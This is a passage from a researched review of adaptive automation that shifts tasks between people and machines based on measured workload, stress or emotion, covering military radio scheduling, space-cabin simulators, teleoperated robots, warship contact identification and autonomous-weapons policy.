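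The gains show that, unsurprisingly, people count better when they do not have to listen to unrelated messages. It is less clear whether this requires an EEG cap, because the experiment had no condition in which all mission messages arrived as text throughout the busy trial. The scheduler seems to have sent almost all of them as text anyway, since people who had heard some of the messages would probably have scored above 0% on the questions.

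The two papers also differ on what the scheduler diverted. The 2006 paper says at one point that low-priority count reports went to the handheld, while the 2012 paper says mission messages did. If participants could read some counts instead of remembering them, that could explain part of the improvement.

The loss of awareness may have seemed total because the questions came at the end of the busy trial, before participants had caught up. According to the 2006 paper, they had not had time to read the messages; according to the 2012 paper, they chose to ignore them in favor of more important tasks. Awareness had more than doubled indoors, where the questions covered mission-critical information and the orders to wait gave people quiet periods of up to three minutes in which to read. Deferring messages probably works much better when a lull follows soon.

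### A deferred message that turns out to matter

Suppose a platoon leader is in a firefight at a crossroads when a neighboring platoon reports that it is moving into a warehouse to the east. The leader doesn't need to do anything in response, so the report has low priority. Because the sensors indicate high workload, the report goes to the handheld as text and an icon appears.

Four minutes later, armed figures appear at the warehouse windows. The report is now the most important message in the queue, but it is still marked low priority and the leader has not read it. The danger is realistic, since Dorneich and colleagues write that commanders need to follow messages meant for other units to avoid firing on those units.

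The designers can reply that the leader would probably have missed the report anyway. In the outdoor trials, people without the scheduler answered 30% of the questions about such messages and got about a third of the counts and squad movements wrong, so they lost important and unimportant information alike. With the scheduler, the information people lost was in messages that somebody had judged less important, and they could still read the text. If an unaided leader has a 30% chance of knowing about the warehouse, deferring the report is better as long as the leader is more than 30% likely to read it before opening fire.

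This is a good argument for a short firefight, but it depends on the assumption that people miss messages at random. A leader watching the warehouse may notice the word "warehouse" on the radio while ignoring everything else. The scheduler used only the priority label and the workload estimate.

Deferring messages by category also removes the protection of repetition. If three separate messages mention the other platoon's move, and the leader has an independent 30% chance of taking in each, the chance of catching at least one is 66%. The scheduler would defer all three, so the leader may have no idea where friendly troops are until the fighting eases, rather than the patchy picture that comes from missing messages haphazardly.

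The leader also has to know that a message is waiting. On an ordinary radio, people often hear that someone is speaking even if they miss the words, and can ask for a repeat. The icon and the list of texts replace this cue but do not show whether a waiting message matters. The leader has to read it to find out, which is the work the scheduler was supposed to postpone.

Dorneich and colleagues acknowledge that a soldier who does not hear an expected report may not be able to tell whether the scheduler diverted it or something has gone wrong in the mission. They also warn that late replies could break coordination between teams. The alerts they describe went only to the recipient, so the platoon in the warehouse might assume that the leader had heard its report.

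A designer could reduce these risks by raising a message's priority when the situation changes, or by showing a few words about each deferred report of friendly positions. The first requires the machine to assess the battle much better than Honeywell's scheduler did, and the second takes up some of the attention the scheduler had freed.

The researchers recommend deferring messages only during temporary overload, because deferral reduces soldiers' awareness. But under the switch-off rule, the diversion continues through a long fight because the soldier has no time to read the texts, and the soldier misses more and more information.

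### Muscle noise, running soldiers and borrowed backpacks

Much of the work went into getting a usable signal from a walking person. In the Minneapolis trials, the software used a sensor near the eye to subtract blinks from the EEG and filtered out frequencies below 2 Hz and above 50 Hz. The researchers chose EEG channels that movement disturbed less, and calibrated the classifier for each participant with five to ten minutes each of easy and hard work. The classifier was right more than 70% of the time for every participant, and up to 95% for some.

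*An Evaluation of Real-time Cognitive State Classification in a Harsh Operational Environment* (Dorneich, Mathan and colleagues, 2007) reports a later, harder test with a platoon of 32 National Guard soldiers at the Army's Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland. The soldiers' training ended with a 24-hour mission that included a night march, a village search and opponents who fired stinging soap bullets. The researchers fitted four leaders with sensors and tested only the workload estimate.

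The computers were still too bulky for the leaders to carry, so a member of the research team followed each leader with a laptop in a backpack, staying within 30 meters to keep the wireless connection. Muscles produce much of the electrical activity above 70 Hz, so the software used that range to detect muscle noise and discarded the affected stretches of EEG. This keeps bad data out of the estimate, but it probably removes the most data when a leader is running and shouting, which is also when overload is likely.

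Nobody could script the mission to include easy and hard periods, so two experts watched the video, read the notes and labeled each leader's workload from moment to moment. They agreed 84% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. Using EEG alone, the classifier scored between 76% and 83% for the platoon leader and between 66% and 75% for the platoon sergeant, depending on how the researchers divided the data for training and testing. Adding the time between heartbeats raised the best result to 95%.

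The classifier was trained and tested on parts of the same recordings, so these scores do not show how well it would work on another day. It may also have scored well partly by using the heart data to detect exertion, because a leader running toward a building has a fast heartbeat and probably looks overloaded to someone watching the video.

### From the scheduler to a commander's screen

Schmorrow predicted that in 30 years people would remember DARPA for augmented cognition. DARPA's report called the second phase "an unqualified success", and the Army planned to add the technology to its equipment for infantry soldiers. By 2007, the software ran on the soldier's own computer during an exercise at Fort Dix in New Jersey. *Augmented Cognition Transition* (Dorneich, Whitlow and colleagues, 2009) reports that the software classified a squad leader's workload with more than 80% accuracy from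 EEG alone. The team also tested dry electrodes under combat helmets. In 2009, the team still described the system as moving toward use in future Army equipment.

By then, the system instead sent its estimate of a soldier's workload to a commander's display, and the commander decided whether to act on it. A commander can consider things a priority label leaves out, such as which platoon is near which warehouse. But the commander now has another display to watch, and may be as overloaded as the soldier.

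AFCEA, a defense electronics association, reported that the Army office responsible for soldiers' equipment asked about also using EEG in helmets to monitor brain injuries from explosions. Honeywell applied its methods to pilots in simulators as well, where it reduced the EEG to a single measure of mental effort, according to AOPA's *Finding your mental sweet spot*.

Researchers still study wearable EEG for people who move around at work. *Feasibility of an EEG based dynamic suboptimal cognitive monitoring for field neuroergonomics* applies it to construction workers to identify when they are most likely to make mistakes. Like other EEG classifiers, its classifier was less accurate on people it had not been trained on.

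## Stress as the trigger: a simulated life-support system and a two-armed robot

Honeywell's scheduler and the earlier systems responded to how busy or attentive a person seemed. Engineers and psychologists at the University of Sheffield tried to detect when an operator was close to failing but still seemed to be coping. More recently, a group at the University of Hong Kong built a robot that helps when its operator seems frustrated, tired or stressed.

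### Keeping a space capsule's air breathable

The Sheffield group used the Cabin Air Management System, a simulation of the air supply in a space capsule. According to *Design of an Adaptive Human-Machine System Based on Dynamical Pattern Recognition*, the system's developers wrote it for the European Space Agency to study performance and mental stress in a closed cabin.

The operator has to keep oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within set ranges. Automatic controllers normally do this. If one fails, the operator must control that variable by hand, run tests to find the fault and start the repair. The operator also acknowledges alarms and, every minute, records the oxygen tank level.

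Ting, Nassef and colleagues described the group's adaptive system in 2010 in *Real-time adaptive automation system based on identification of operator functional state (OFS)*. For these experiments, the researchers left out the fault-finding and varied the difficulty by changing how many variables the operator had to control by hand.

### Strain before errors

Ting and colleagues wanted to detect a compromised state, in which operators can still manage predictable demands but may not be able to handle an unexpected or difficult problem. Many adaptive systems instead take work away whenever they detect high workload. The idea of a compromised state draws on the work of Robert Hockey, a psychologist in the group, who argued that people under pressure protect their most important goal by trying harder. Their performance on the main task can therefore look fine until they can't try any harder.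 The extra effort has side effects, such as riskier shortcuts and greater physiological activation.

Suppose two operators each control four variables by hand and keep all of them in range. One does it comfortably, while the other has to concentrate hard and has begun to neglect the tank records. A trigger based on main-task performance would respond the same way to both, but the strained operator is more likely to fail if something else goes wrong.

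To find the point where effort stops being enough, the researchers used a method from materials testing, in which engineers increase the load on a part and then reduce it. Eleven participants, all researchers or doctoral students with more than ten hours of training, controlled one, three, four and then five variables by hand, then went through the same steps in reverse. On average, they kept the variables in range more than 95% of the time, but only 90% when they controlled all five. They felt more anxious at higher loads. An EEG index of mental load also rose with the number of variables, but heart rate variability did not change significantly.

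These results are consistent with Hockey's theory but do not test it well. The EEG index rose as the task got harder, so it may have measured only workload. To show that it detects a compromised state, the researchers would have had to compare people under the same load and check whether those with worse readings coped less well with a surprise.

### From body signals to a level of automation

The adaptive system used the EEG index and heart rate variability in a slow band, with waves lasting about ten seconds. The index divides theta power at the front of the head by alpha power further back. The researchers call it the task load index, but it is unrelated to NASA's questionnaire of that name. A rise in theta counts as a sign of more load in this index, unlike in NASA's engagement index.

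A fuzzy model then predicted how much of the time the operator would keep the variables in range. Fuzzy logic uses rules stated in words and allows a reading to belong partly to each of several categories, such as "small" and "medium". A psychologist helped write the rules from theory, and the software adjusted the categories and the weight of each rule to fit each person's data. The table shows most of the rules, with a dash for each combination that the researchers considered inapplicable.

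| EEG index | Small heart rate variability | Medium | Big |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | – | High time in range | Very high |
| Medium | Medium | High | High |
| Big | Low | Medium | High |
| Very big | Low | Low | – |

Suppose an operator's heart rate variability is 0.7 small and 0.2 medium, and the EEG index is 0.8 big and 0.3 very big. Each rule applies as strongly as the weaker of its two conditions:

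- small variability and a big index predict low time in range, with strength 0.7
- small variability and a very big index predict low, with strength 0.3
- medium variability and a big index predict medium, with strength 0.2
- medium variability and a very big index predict low, with strength 0.2

If "low" means 70% of the time, "medium" means 80% and all the rules have equal weight, the prediction is roughly

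(0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 70 + 0.2 × 80 + 0.2 × 70) / 1.4 = 71%

The real model combines curves rather than single values, but the principle is the same.

Another set of rules combined this prediction with how far the variables had drifted into a warning zone between the normal and error ranges. For the operator in the example, moderate drift would lead to a medium prediction of error. If that exceeded the threshold, the system would raise automation by one level, moving work from manual to automatic control.

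However, the body signals affect the predicted error only when drift is moderate. The rules predict little error when drift is low and a lot when it is high, regardless of how strained the operator is. This version could therefore miss the person the researchers most wanted to help, someone under strain whose gauges still look normal. In later trials, the researchers removed the drift signal.

The system averaged the body signals over about two minutes. It also responded immediately to an actual error, then waited 150 seconds to avoid rapid switching. When it neither detected nor predicted an error, it lowered the automation by one step. Ting and colleagues don't describe any warning to the operator or any way to refuse a change.

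They acknowledge that a low EEG index may mean that the task is easy, that the person is not trying or that the person is exhausted. If a tired operator gives up, the index could fall from big to small while heart rate variability stays medium. Under the rules in the table, predicted performance would then rise from medium to high, and the system could hand work back to someone who can no longer do it. The system would correct this only after errors appeared.

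### More automation, fewer errors

Nine of the eleven people then tested the system in three 40-minute runs. In one run, automation increased only after an actual error. The other two runs used the full system, which also responded to predicted errors. In a session some weeks later, the volunteers repeated the runs without the drift signal.

| | Full system | Errors only | Full system, repeated |
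|---|---|---|---|
| First session: average error score | 0.048 | 0.073 | 0.064 |
| First session: average level of automation | 1.83 | 0.51 | 1.29 |
| Later session: average error score | 0.042 | 0.076 | 0.056 |
| Later session: average level of automation | 1.22 | 0.49 | 1.23 |

The full system had lower average error scores in both sessions, but it also used at least two and a half times as much automation. The operators had no faults to diagnose, so more automation would probably have reduced errors whenever it came on. One volunteer avoided errors almost completely with the full system because it kept the automation high throughout. To show that the timing mattered, the researchers would have needed to compare the full system with a run that had the same amount of automation at other times, as NASA's experiments did with yoked groups.

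In the first session, six of the nine operators had a lower error score in one run with the full system than in the errors-only run, and only four did in the other full-system run. These results do not support the claim by Ting and colleagues that all the operators benefited through fewer system errors. The researchers also report less subjective strain with the full system, but they give no figures for it.

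### Losing a task because you are struggling

A machine that steps in when someone does badly also signals to them that they are doing badly. In 2012, Juergen Sauer, a psychologist at the University of Fribourg, and two colleagues examined how operators respond to this. They trained 36 people for three hours on a version of the same cabin simulator and divided them into three groups. The level of automation changed in response to events in the task for one group and in response to the operator's performance for another, while the third group chose the level themselves. Everyone then worked for four hours, partly in noise and partly in quiet.

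None of the three arrangements clearly led to better performance. People who chose for themselves managed the system more actively and felt more confident than people in the two automatic groups. Those whose performance controlled the automation reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety than the other groups.

In *Teaming With Technology*, a statistical review of 35 studies, Johnson (2025) suggests that operators may worry about "being taken over" when they falter. This is plausible because operators in the event-triggered group did not report the same strain, even though their automation also changed without their consent. Losing control of the decision therefore cannot explain the whole difference.

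The strain may have come from badly timed help rather than from feeling judged. Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell later tested many rules for triggering help when performance fell, using data from three experiments with 10, 38 and 40 people. They varied the task, the baseline and how far performance had to fall, but no rule worked convincingly. The rules were generally better at avoiding missed cases than false alarms. Frequent unnecessary changes could tire and annoy even people who did not take them as criticism.

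Experiments on criticism from machines give mixed results. In *Human and machine-induced social stress in complex work environments* (2023), 90 people received extensive training on a simulated job. A person or a machine then gave some of them negative feedback and excluded them, but this affected neither their performance nor their mood. In another experiment, with 102 people doing simpler tests, similar treatment worsened their mood. Neither experiment involved taking a task away from anyone, which may feel worse than a critical message.

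Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving two groups identical changes at identical times, but telling one group that the changes followed a schedule and the other that its mistakes triggered them. If only the second group became more anxious, the perceived reason for the changes would be responsible.

When stress is the trigger, a takeover that makes the operator more anxious may prolong itself, because the system may treat that anxiety as a need for more help and keep the task. Operators who learn that visible stress leads to a takeover may also try to hide their stress.

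Johnson is more optimistic and cites the 2012 experiment and one from 2013 to conclude that triggers based on events or the operator's state often prevent overload "without feeling punitive". But no group in the 2012 experiment had automation triggered by bodily or emotional state, so that experiment supports this conclusion only for event triggers. Johnson also finds that state triggers produced the largest benefits across the 35 studies. However, the review also counted systems as adaptive if people changed the level of automation themselves, so its overall averages do not show that a machine should make the choice.

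People under stress can apparently make reasonable choices about automation. In 2011, Sauer's group trained 60 people on the simulator and let them set the level of automation whenever they wanted, after a prompt, or when the system required a choice. All three methods reduced the harmful effects of noise, partly because people chose more automation in noise. Requiring a choice worked slightly better than the other two. These operators had four hours of training, and the result may not apply to a sudden emergency, where Rouse's point about having no attention to spare is stronger. The ten-second button tested by Bailey and colleagues suggests that workload also depends on how operators make the choice.

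### A robot that helps when its operator seems frustrated

Liang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Shared Autonomy*, tested a trigger based on emotion with people controlling a two-armed robot remotely. The operator holds two mechanical arms, and two robot arms copy their movements. The operator sees the workspace only through a camera.

Participants put three blocks into a cup, inserted test tubes into a rack, and held a tube with one arm while using the other to put a block into it. They attempted each task three times. Ten people worked without help, ten received help triggered by the geometry of the task, and the other ten received help triggered by their estimated emotional state.

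The system used video of the operator's face, pulse sensors on both forearms and the movements of the arms. It used these to estimate the probability of seven states: neutral, focused, happy, fatigued, frustrated, stressed and sad. It added the probabilities of the last four and offered help if the total stayed above a threshold for one second.

Suppose the estimated probabilities are 0.10 for fatigued, 0.25 for frustrated, 0.15 for stressed and 0.05 for sad, a total of 0.55. With a threshold of 0.5, the robot starts helping if the total stays that high, even if focused, at 0.35, is the most likely single state. The robot would then interrupt someone who was probably struggling, though the system could not identify how.

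When helping, the computer planned a path to an object and moved one robot arm there, while the operator kept control of the other. The operator's own arm moved along the same path, so the operator could feel that the computer had taken over. The operator could stop the help, but it did not end just because the estimate improved. Messages also appeared on the screen, but Liang and colleagues found that participants concentrating on the camera view overlooked them. They also found that unexpected help led to minor conflicts over control.

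### An estimate that was right a quarter of the time

After each task, participants watched their recordings and labeled how they had felt at moments the software had flagged. The estimator matched 25.9% of the labels in the emotion-triggered group. The researchers combined sad with stressed for this test, so random guessing among the six remaining states would score about 17%. Always answering "focused" would probably have scored much higher, because operators spent most of their time in that state, but it would never have triggered help.

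The estimator outperformed four other models, which scored between 7.7% and 14.2%. But those models could not output the labels "focused", "happy" or "frustrated", so they were easy to beat. Overall accuracy also doesn't show how often help began when the operator was struggling, which matters most for a trigger.

The table gives the main results. Each state is shown as a share of the labels participants chose themselves, with focused and happy counted as productive. Mental workload is on a scale from 0 to 10.

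| | No help | Triggered by geometry | Triggered by emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productive states | 56.7% | 71.4% | 79.2% |
| Neutral state | 29.9% | 19.6% | 9.9% |
| Adverse states | 13.4% | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| Test-tube task completed | 53% | 57% | 40% |
| Mental workload, blocks | 4.3 | 5.9 | 6.2 |
| Mental workload, test tubes | 7.4 | 7.9 | 8.0 |

Liang and colleagues emphasize a 39.7% relative increase in productive states over people with no help. Compared with geometry-triggered help, the gain was about 8 percentage points, all from fewer neutral labels. Adverse states, which the emotional trigger was supposed to reduce, were slightly more common.

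The emotion-triggered group also reported the highest mental workload on both tasks in the table. It completed less of the test-tube task, which was the hardest, than any other group, including people who had no help. The researchers attribute the extra workload on the block task to learning how the robot intervened.

The questionnaire results on frustration and other negative feelings are more favorable. On the block task, people without help reported the fewest negative feelings, and the emotion-triggered group reported fewer than the geometry-triggered group. On the two harder tasks, the emotion-triggered group reported the fewest. That group also gave the highest ratings for control (7.4 out of 10, compared with 6.5 for the geometry-triggered group and 5.8 without help), but it was slightly less satisfied than the geometry-triggered group.

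Liang and colleagues suggest that satisfaction was lower because the system had too little time to adapt to each person. Participants may also have disliked finishing less of the hardest task. Each group had ten different people, and there were no significance tests on these results, so chance could explain many of the differences, including the unfavorable ones. The groups may also have received different amounts of help, so even a reliable difference would not show that emotion was the better basis for deciding when to help.

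### Help for the wrong part of the job

A high stress measurement does not show which part of the job is causing the stress. The Sheffield system could only increase automatic control, and the Hong Kong robot could only move an arm toward an object. Neither response would help much if the operator were struggling to read a crowded display.

In 2013, researchers based mainly at the University of Central Florida tested how much this matters. Sixty students supervised a simulated ground robot. They drove it along a route, watched its video for enemies and a map for changes in the position or number of icons. The driving was easy, but the video and the map competed for the students' visual attention. For 31 students, a sound marked each change on the map, though they still had to find and classify it. For the other 29, the computer drove the robot.

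The sound raised the share of map changes that students identified correctly from 43.6% to 64.0%. Automatic driving raised it only from 44.4% to 47.8%, even though the computer took over an entire task. Part of the sound's advantage was to be expected, because it announced the events the researchers were counting. Still, automating a task did not help much when that task was not the source of the overload.

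Students with the sound also worried less, but they reported more effort and time pressure than those with automatic driving. The researchers suggest that the sound made students aware of changes they were missing, so they tried harder. A system that measured effort might classify the aid as failing and add more help, even though performance had improved.

The experiment also compared constant help with help that switched on and off with the difficulty of the map task. With the variable help, students identified fewer map changes (45.5% versus 51.5%) but more enemies in the video (75.3% versus 71.3%). Difficulty changed every six minutes, and the variable help changed three minutes later to imitate the time a system needs to detect a change. It was therefore on for half of the difficult time and half of the easy time, so its timing matched difficulty no better than chance.

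## Warship command: giving the machine more of the identification work

A warship's command team repeats the same work for every aircraft and vessel near the ship, so a machine can relieve the team by handling some of these contacts. The team merges readings from different sensors into one record per contact, works out what type of aircraft or vessel it is, and decides whether it is friendly, neutral or hostile. It then judges how dangerous the contact is and decides whether to use force. The team must also keep watching contacts it has already identified, because an aircraft that looked like an airliner may leave its air lane and descend toward the ship.

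Tjerk de Greef and Henryk Arciszewski, of the Dutch research organization TNO, designed an adaptive system for this work. In *A Closed-Loop Adaptive System for Command and Control* (2007), they note that many navies were also cutting crews, which left each person with more to do.

### Two opinions on every contact

In most adaptive systems, either the person or the machine does a task at any given moment. In the Dutch design, both identify every contact all the time, and the combat system stores their conclusions separately. A handoff changes which conclusion counts, so the machine doesn't have to catch up when it takes over. It can also warn the officer when the two conclusions differ, which often means new information has arrived since the officer last looked.

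De Greef and Arciszewski define four levels of automation.

| Level | What the machine does with its own conclusion |
|---|---|
| Advice | Shows it when the officer asks |
| Consent | Also alerts the officer when the two conclusions differ |
| Veto | Acts on it and alerts the officer, who can intervene |
| System | Acts on it and takes over full responsibility for the task |

Despite its name, the consent level leaves every decision with the officer. The levels apply to particular tasks and contacts, so the machine could identify the merchant ships while the officer identifies the aircraft. Users set upper and lower limits on the automation in advance to keep the machine from taking on responsibility they don't want it to have.

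If the officer seems overloaded, the machine takes over the work that matters least to the officer's situation awareness and returns it when things are quieter. A separate safety net, which is a critical-event trigger, covers individual contacts that the officer has missed or left undecided. It acts when a contact reaches a set distance from the ship and, for example, is still unidentified or is a hostile missile that the crew has not yet engaged.

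### Slow answers and difficult contacts

De Greef and Arciszewski doubted that they could measure workload directly, because an overloaded officer would probably neglect to report it and TNO colleagues had found bodily signals hard to use in naval command. They therefore combined the officer's performance with a model of the situation.

The researchers measured performance by how quickly the officer answered alerts and how many differences between the two conclusions had built up. In 2007 they tested the first measure on recordings of a warfare officer who had worked without adaptive help. The officer took an average of 32.9 seconds to answer an alert. They added the standard error of 3 seconds to get a threshold of 35.9 seconds. In one scenario, seven of the 21 answers were slower than that and would have given the machine more authority. The rule also seemed to miss one case where it should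 have triggered.

A trigger that responds to a third of all alerts is probably too sensitive. The standard error measures the precision of the average and is a poor guide to how much individual answers vary. It would shrink with more recordings, and a larger share of ordinary answers would then exceed the threshold. The alerts were also unevenly spread. The officer's record has no entries for more than seven minutes, then five within seven seconds near the end. De Greef and Arciszewski concluded that the trigger needed more information.

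They took it from a model by their colleague Mark Neerincx, which estimates the load a situation places on a person from how much of the time the person is busy, how demanding the thinking is and how often the person switches between tasks. In the naval version, the total number of contacts indicates how busy the officer is, and the number of unknown, suspect and hostile contacts indicates how hard the officer has to think. The system can also project the contacts' paths to estimate how many will enter the officer's sector in the next few minutes, so it could help before performance drops.

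The performance measure counts every difference between the officer's identifications and the machine's against the officer, even if the machine is wrong, and the situation model does not fix this. If the machine misidentified a group of aircraft that the officer had identified correctly, the officer would appear to be falling behind, and the system might give the machine more authority over those aircraft.

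### One aircraft as traffic rises

Suppose an officer is responsible for nine contacts, including an aircraft in a civilian air lane that both the officer and the machine have labelled neutral. The aircraft drifts out of the lane, and the machine changes its own label to suspect. At the consent level, the officer gets an alert, answers it within 20 seconds and calls the aircraft by radio. The pilot is avoiding a storm, so the officer keeps the neutral label, which takes precedence over the machine's.

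Half an hour later there are 34 contacts, and 16 of them are behaving suspiciously. The officer now takes 50 seconds to answer an alert, and the number of unresolved differences is growing. Both parts of the trigger indicate overload, so the system moves identification of routine contacts, including this aircraft, to the veto level. The officer concentrates on a group of fast boats.

Then the aircraft turns toward the ship and descends. The machine relabels it as suspect and alerts the officer, who can change the label but has not been following the aircraft for the past ten minutes. There is a good case for returning the contact to the officer because it is no longer routine, but this would add a difficult contact to the load of someone the system has just classified as overloaded. If the officer takes it back but has not identified it by the time it reaches the safety distance, the safety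 net activates. Once traffic thins, the officer gets the routine contacts back as well.

### Tests with students and naval personnel

The designers first checked the situation model with 18 students, who identified contacts in three scenarios and rated their workload every 100 seconds. The scenarios had 9, 19 and 34 contacts, of which 1, 7 and 16 behaved in a hostile way. Workload rose significantly from each scenario to the next. Because the total number of contacts and the number of hostile contacts rose together, the experiment could not show how much each contributed.

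A second experiment used four warfare officers and four assistants from the Royal Netherlands Navy. After a day of training, they worked through 20-minute scenarios in which they steered a simulated ship, identified everything around it, directed a helicopter and defended against attack. Two scenarios involved conventional warfare, and two involved smugglers and a possible terrorist attack.

*Adaptive Automation Based on an Object-Oriented Task Model* (De Greef, Arciszewski and Neerincx, 2010) appears to report the same experiment. It gives an overall efficiency effect of 60% for the adaptive system, rising to 65% in the more complicated scenarios. The researchers found no negative side effects, and ratings of workload and trust were about the same with and without the adaptive system.

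This is a large benefit, but the experiment compared the adaptive system only with a non-adaptive one. Like the Sheffield experiments, it therefore does not show that the trigger fired at the right times. The trigger relied mainly on performance and less on the situation model. The 2007 replay is the best guide to how often such a trigger fires, but it covers only one officer.

The runs without adaptive help support the designers' doubts about measuring workload, because a trigger based on participants' ratings would not have detected that they were falling behind. In the smuggling scenarios, participants had more ambiguous contacts, answered more slowly and left more alerts waiting, but did not rate their workload any higher. De Greef and Arciszewski think participants kept their workload comfortable by watching a smaller area around the ship and accepting the added risk. One participant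 admitted that he should often have given the maximum rating, because he had not finished the work.

A trigger based on waiting alerts could also activate when the operator isn't overloaded. In the harder scenarios, warfare officers left more alerts waiting than their assistants did. The navy trains assistants to build a complete picture and officers to concentrate on possible threats, so the officers may have been setting priorities.

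### Measuring workload in an Aegis command center

In *Evaluation of an EEG-workload model in the Aegis simulation environment* (2005), Berka, Levendowski and colleagues recorded EEG from five people who worked as identification supervisors in a simulation of the Aegis ship-defense system. Software calculated a workload value from the EEG every second.

The researchers checked whether high values coincided with difficult events. High values coincided with nearly all the moments when people were selecting and identifying contacts or responding to alerts, 77% of the moments when people hooked a contact (selected it on the display) and 70% of the queries. More than 95% of the high values occurred during difficult events, though that share also depends on how common those events were.

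A preliminary version of the index adjusted the task's demands during the sessions, but the published results come from later analysis and cover only the detection of difficult events. Berka and colleagues describe the study as a first step toward a system that would reassign tasks. It did not test whether reassigning tasks would help people identify contacts. As in the drone experiments, a simple event trigger might work just as well, because a combat system already records when an alert is open.

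### From identifying to firing

The Dutch scheme treats engaging a contact as one of the tasks attached to that contact, just like identifying it. In principle, a trigger based on the officer's state could therefore give the machine the decision to fire. Unlike a wrong label, which the officer can correct, a launch may be impossible to undo.

Such a trigger would tend to remove human judgment when the decision is hardest. Unknown and suspect contacts raise the officer's estimated load, and they are also the ones for which it is least clear whether to fire. De Greef and Arciszewski point out that many unknown contacts usually mean that data are lacking, so the machine may do no better than the officer. An enemy who knew about the trigger could also set it off by sending in many ambiguous boats and aircraft.

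The safety net for missiles is different because it depends on the missile's distance, so the crew can know in advance when it will act. They can also restrict it to contacts that are almost certainly missiles.

### The Pentagon's rule on human judgment

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023, sets US policy on such weapons. The 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Officials who worked on the update explained in War on the Rocks that it does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack.

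The directive's definitions depend mainly on the operator's role in selecting targets, according to a Congressional Research Service primer (March 2026). A weapon that changed its level of automation with the operator's state could therefore change category during a battle. The Department of Defense does not apply the directive to systems that are not weapons, so a separate identification aid might fall outside it, even though an officer would rely on its labels when deciding whether to fire.

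The policy is under revision. On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that, to keep up with AI (CSIS, *Defining Autonomy*). The deadline was in early September. In late July, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) still described the update as a future step. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defense secretary to ask how the department would limit the risks if a revision sped up deployment, shortened testing or reduced the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment (Gallego, 2026).

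A Senate panel has approved a more specific standard, described in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Each weapon would have to let people supervise it, intervene and take manual control, give operators adequate monitoring data, and keep records of how it selected targets. A weapon could meet all of these requirements while its operator was too overloaded to supervise it or intervene.

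### Speed and consent

The argument for letting the machine fire is that people may be too slow. A missile flying at 300 meters a second covers about 10 kilometers in the 32.9 seconds that the Dutch officer took on average to answer an alert. That officer would presumably respond faster to an incoming missile, but several other alerts may already be waiting, and an overwhelmed officer might not decide in time.

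A common compromise is for the machine to prepare the attack and the officer to approve it. But Kohn, Jacobs and colleagues (2022) warn in *An Approach and Three-Dimension Taxonomy for Adaptive User Interfaces* that overburdened operators may rely too much on automation. An officer with a dozen alerts waiting may approve a recommended attack without examining it. The log would then record human approval, although the machine had in effect made the decision.

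The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* interprets the Pentagon's rule as requiring that operators be able to understand, intervene in and override a weapon's actions. By that standard, a working override button is not enough if the officer has no time to find out what the machine is about to attack.

*Designing by Degree* (2026), by van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues at TNO, proposes a way to divide work between an operator and a fleet of uncrewed naval boats. The boats carry out routine maneuvers automatically and inform the operator afterwards. Actions that could escalate a conflict need the operator's approval, but they also go ahead if a visible countdown runs out without a veto, so approval can easily become a formality. Designers can lock critical tasks so that they never switch to the automatic mode, but the locked mode, as described, still includes the countdown. That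 makes it level 6 on the ten-level scale, where the machine acts unless the operator vetoes the action in time. The paper presents this as a concept, and only four naval experts have evaluated its designs.

Tired soldiers pose the same problem. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) begins its case for human judgment with a Ranger platoon 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. People that tired are likely to make mistakes, and a trigger based on fatigue would take the decision to fire away from them. But their fatigue does not make the machine better at telling friend from enemy. Under the threshold rule for handovers, an ambiguous target raises the expected loss from the machine's decision as well as the person's, so evidence that the person is impaired is not enough to justify a transfer.

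It makes more sense to use the estimate of the officer's stress to give the officer time to decide whether to fire. The machine can take over routine identification, navigation and messages while the officer judges doubtful contacts. When a missile leaves no time for that, a trigger based on distance, with limits set in advance, is more predictable than one based on an estimate of stress.

### Recent military tests

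Researchers have not yet tested this properly. In *Emotion-Aware Cognitive Load Management in Human-AI Teaming for Defense Operations*, Margondai, Von Ahlefeldt and colleagues (2025) simulated an AI that reduced operators' task load when it detected stress. The share of time that operators were overloaded fell from 33.3% to 26.2%. But the operators were 100 virtual agents, and the researchers programmed their stress to depend on task load and the type of AI, so the improvement was largely built into the simulation.

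STAR-SKY is a flight simulator that uses real people to test how pilots and AI should share control. *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* (Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a way to study how control should shift with workload, fatigue, trust and other factors. The team comes from the defense company Thales, the French air force academy's research center and the US Air Force Research Laboratory.

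In a pilot study, participants flew a simulated Rafale fighter, attacked ground targets, refueled in the air and avoided missiles. They flew without assistance, with an autopilot they could switch on, or with an AI that offered to take over altitude and heading. They could accept or reject each offer.

| | No assistance | Autopilot | AI offers to take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission performance | 64% | 81% | 89% |
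| Strikes missed | 33.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| Workload rating, out of 20 | 14.4 | 13.4 | 12.6 |

The averages are consistent with eight flights per condition and three targets per flight. If so, participants missed 8, 3 and 2 of 24 strikes, and the autopilot and AI conditions differ by only one strike. Paul and colleagues also list the AI flights last in each of the two rounds. If participants flew in that order, practice on the same mission may explain part of the gain.

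Participants wore sensors that measured heart activity, breathing and blood oxygen in the front of the brain. The researchers used these measurements to study how the modes affected people, and do not describe them as the trigger for the AI's offers. The results therefore show little about shifting control according to a pilot's state. Paul and colleagues write that the system may let AI bypass the human's choice and take direct control when time is short, but none of the three conditions in the pilot study tested this.

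## Air traffic controllers: relief from overload and protection from boredom

Like an officer identifying contacts on a warship, an air traffic controller follows many aircraft on one display, and the workload can change greatly within an hour. Two European experiments used EEG to respond to these changes. In one, the system simplified the display when controllers were overloaded. In the other, it gave work back to controllers when they had so little to do that their attention drifted.

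### Display aids for busy traffic

*Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index* (Aricò, Borghini and colleagues, 2016) tested the overload system with 12 students finishing three years of training at the French civil aviation school in Toulouse.

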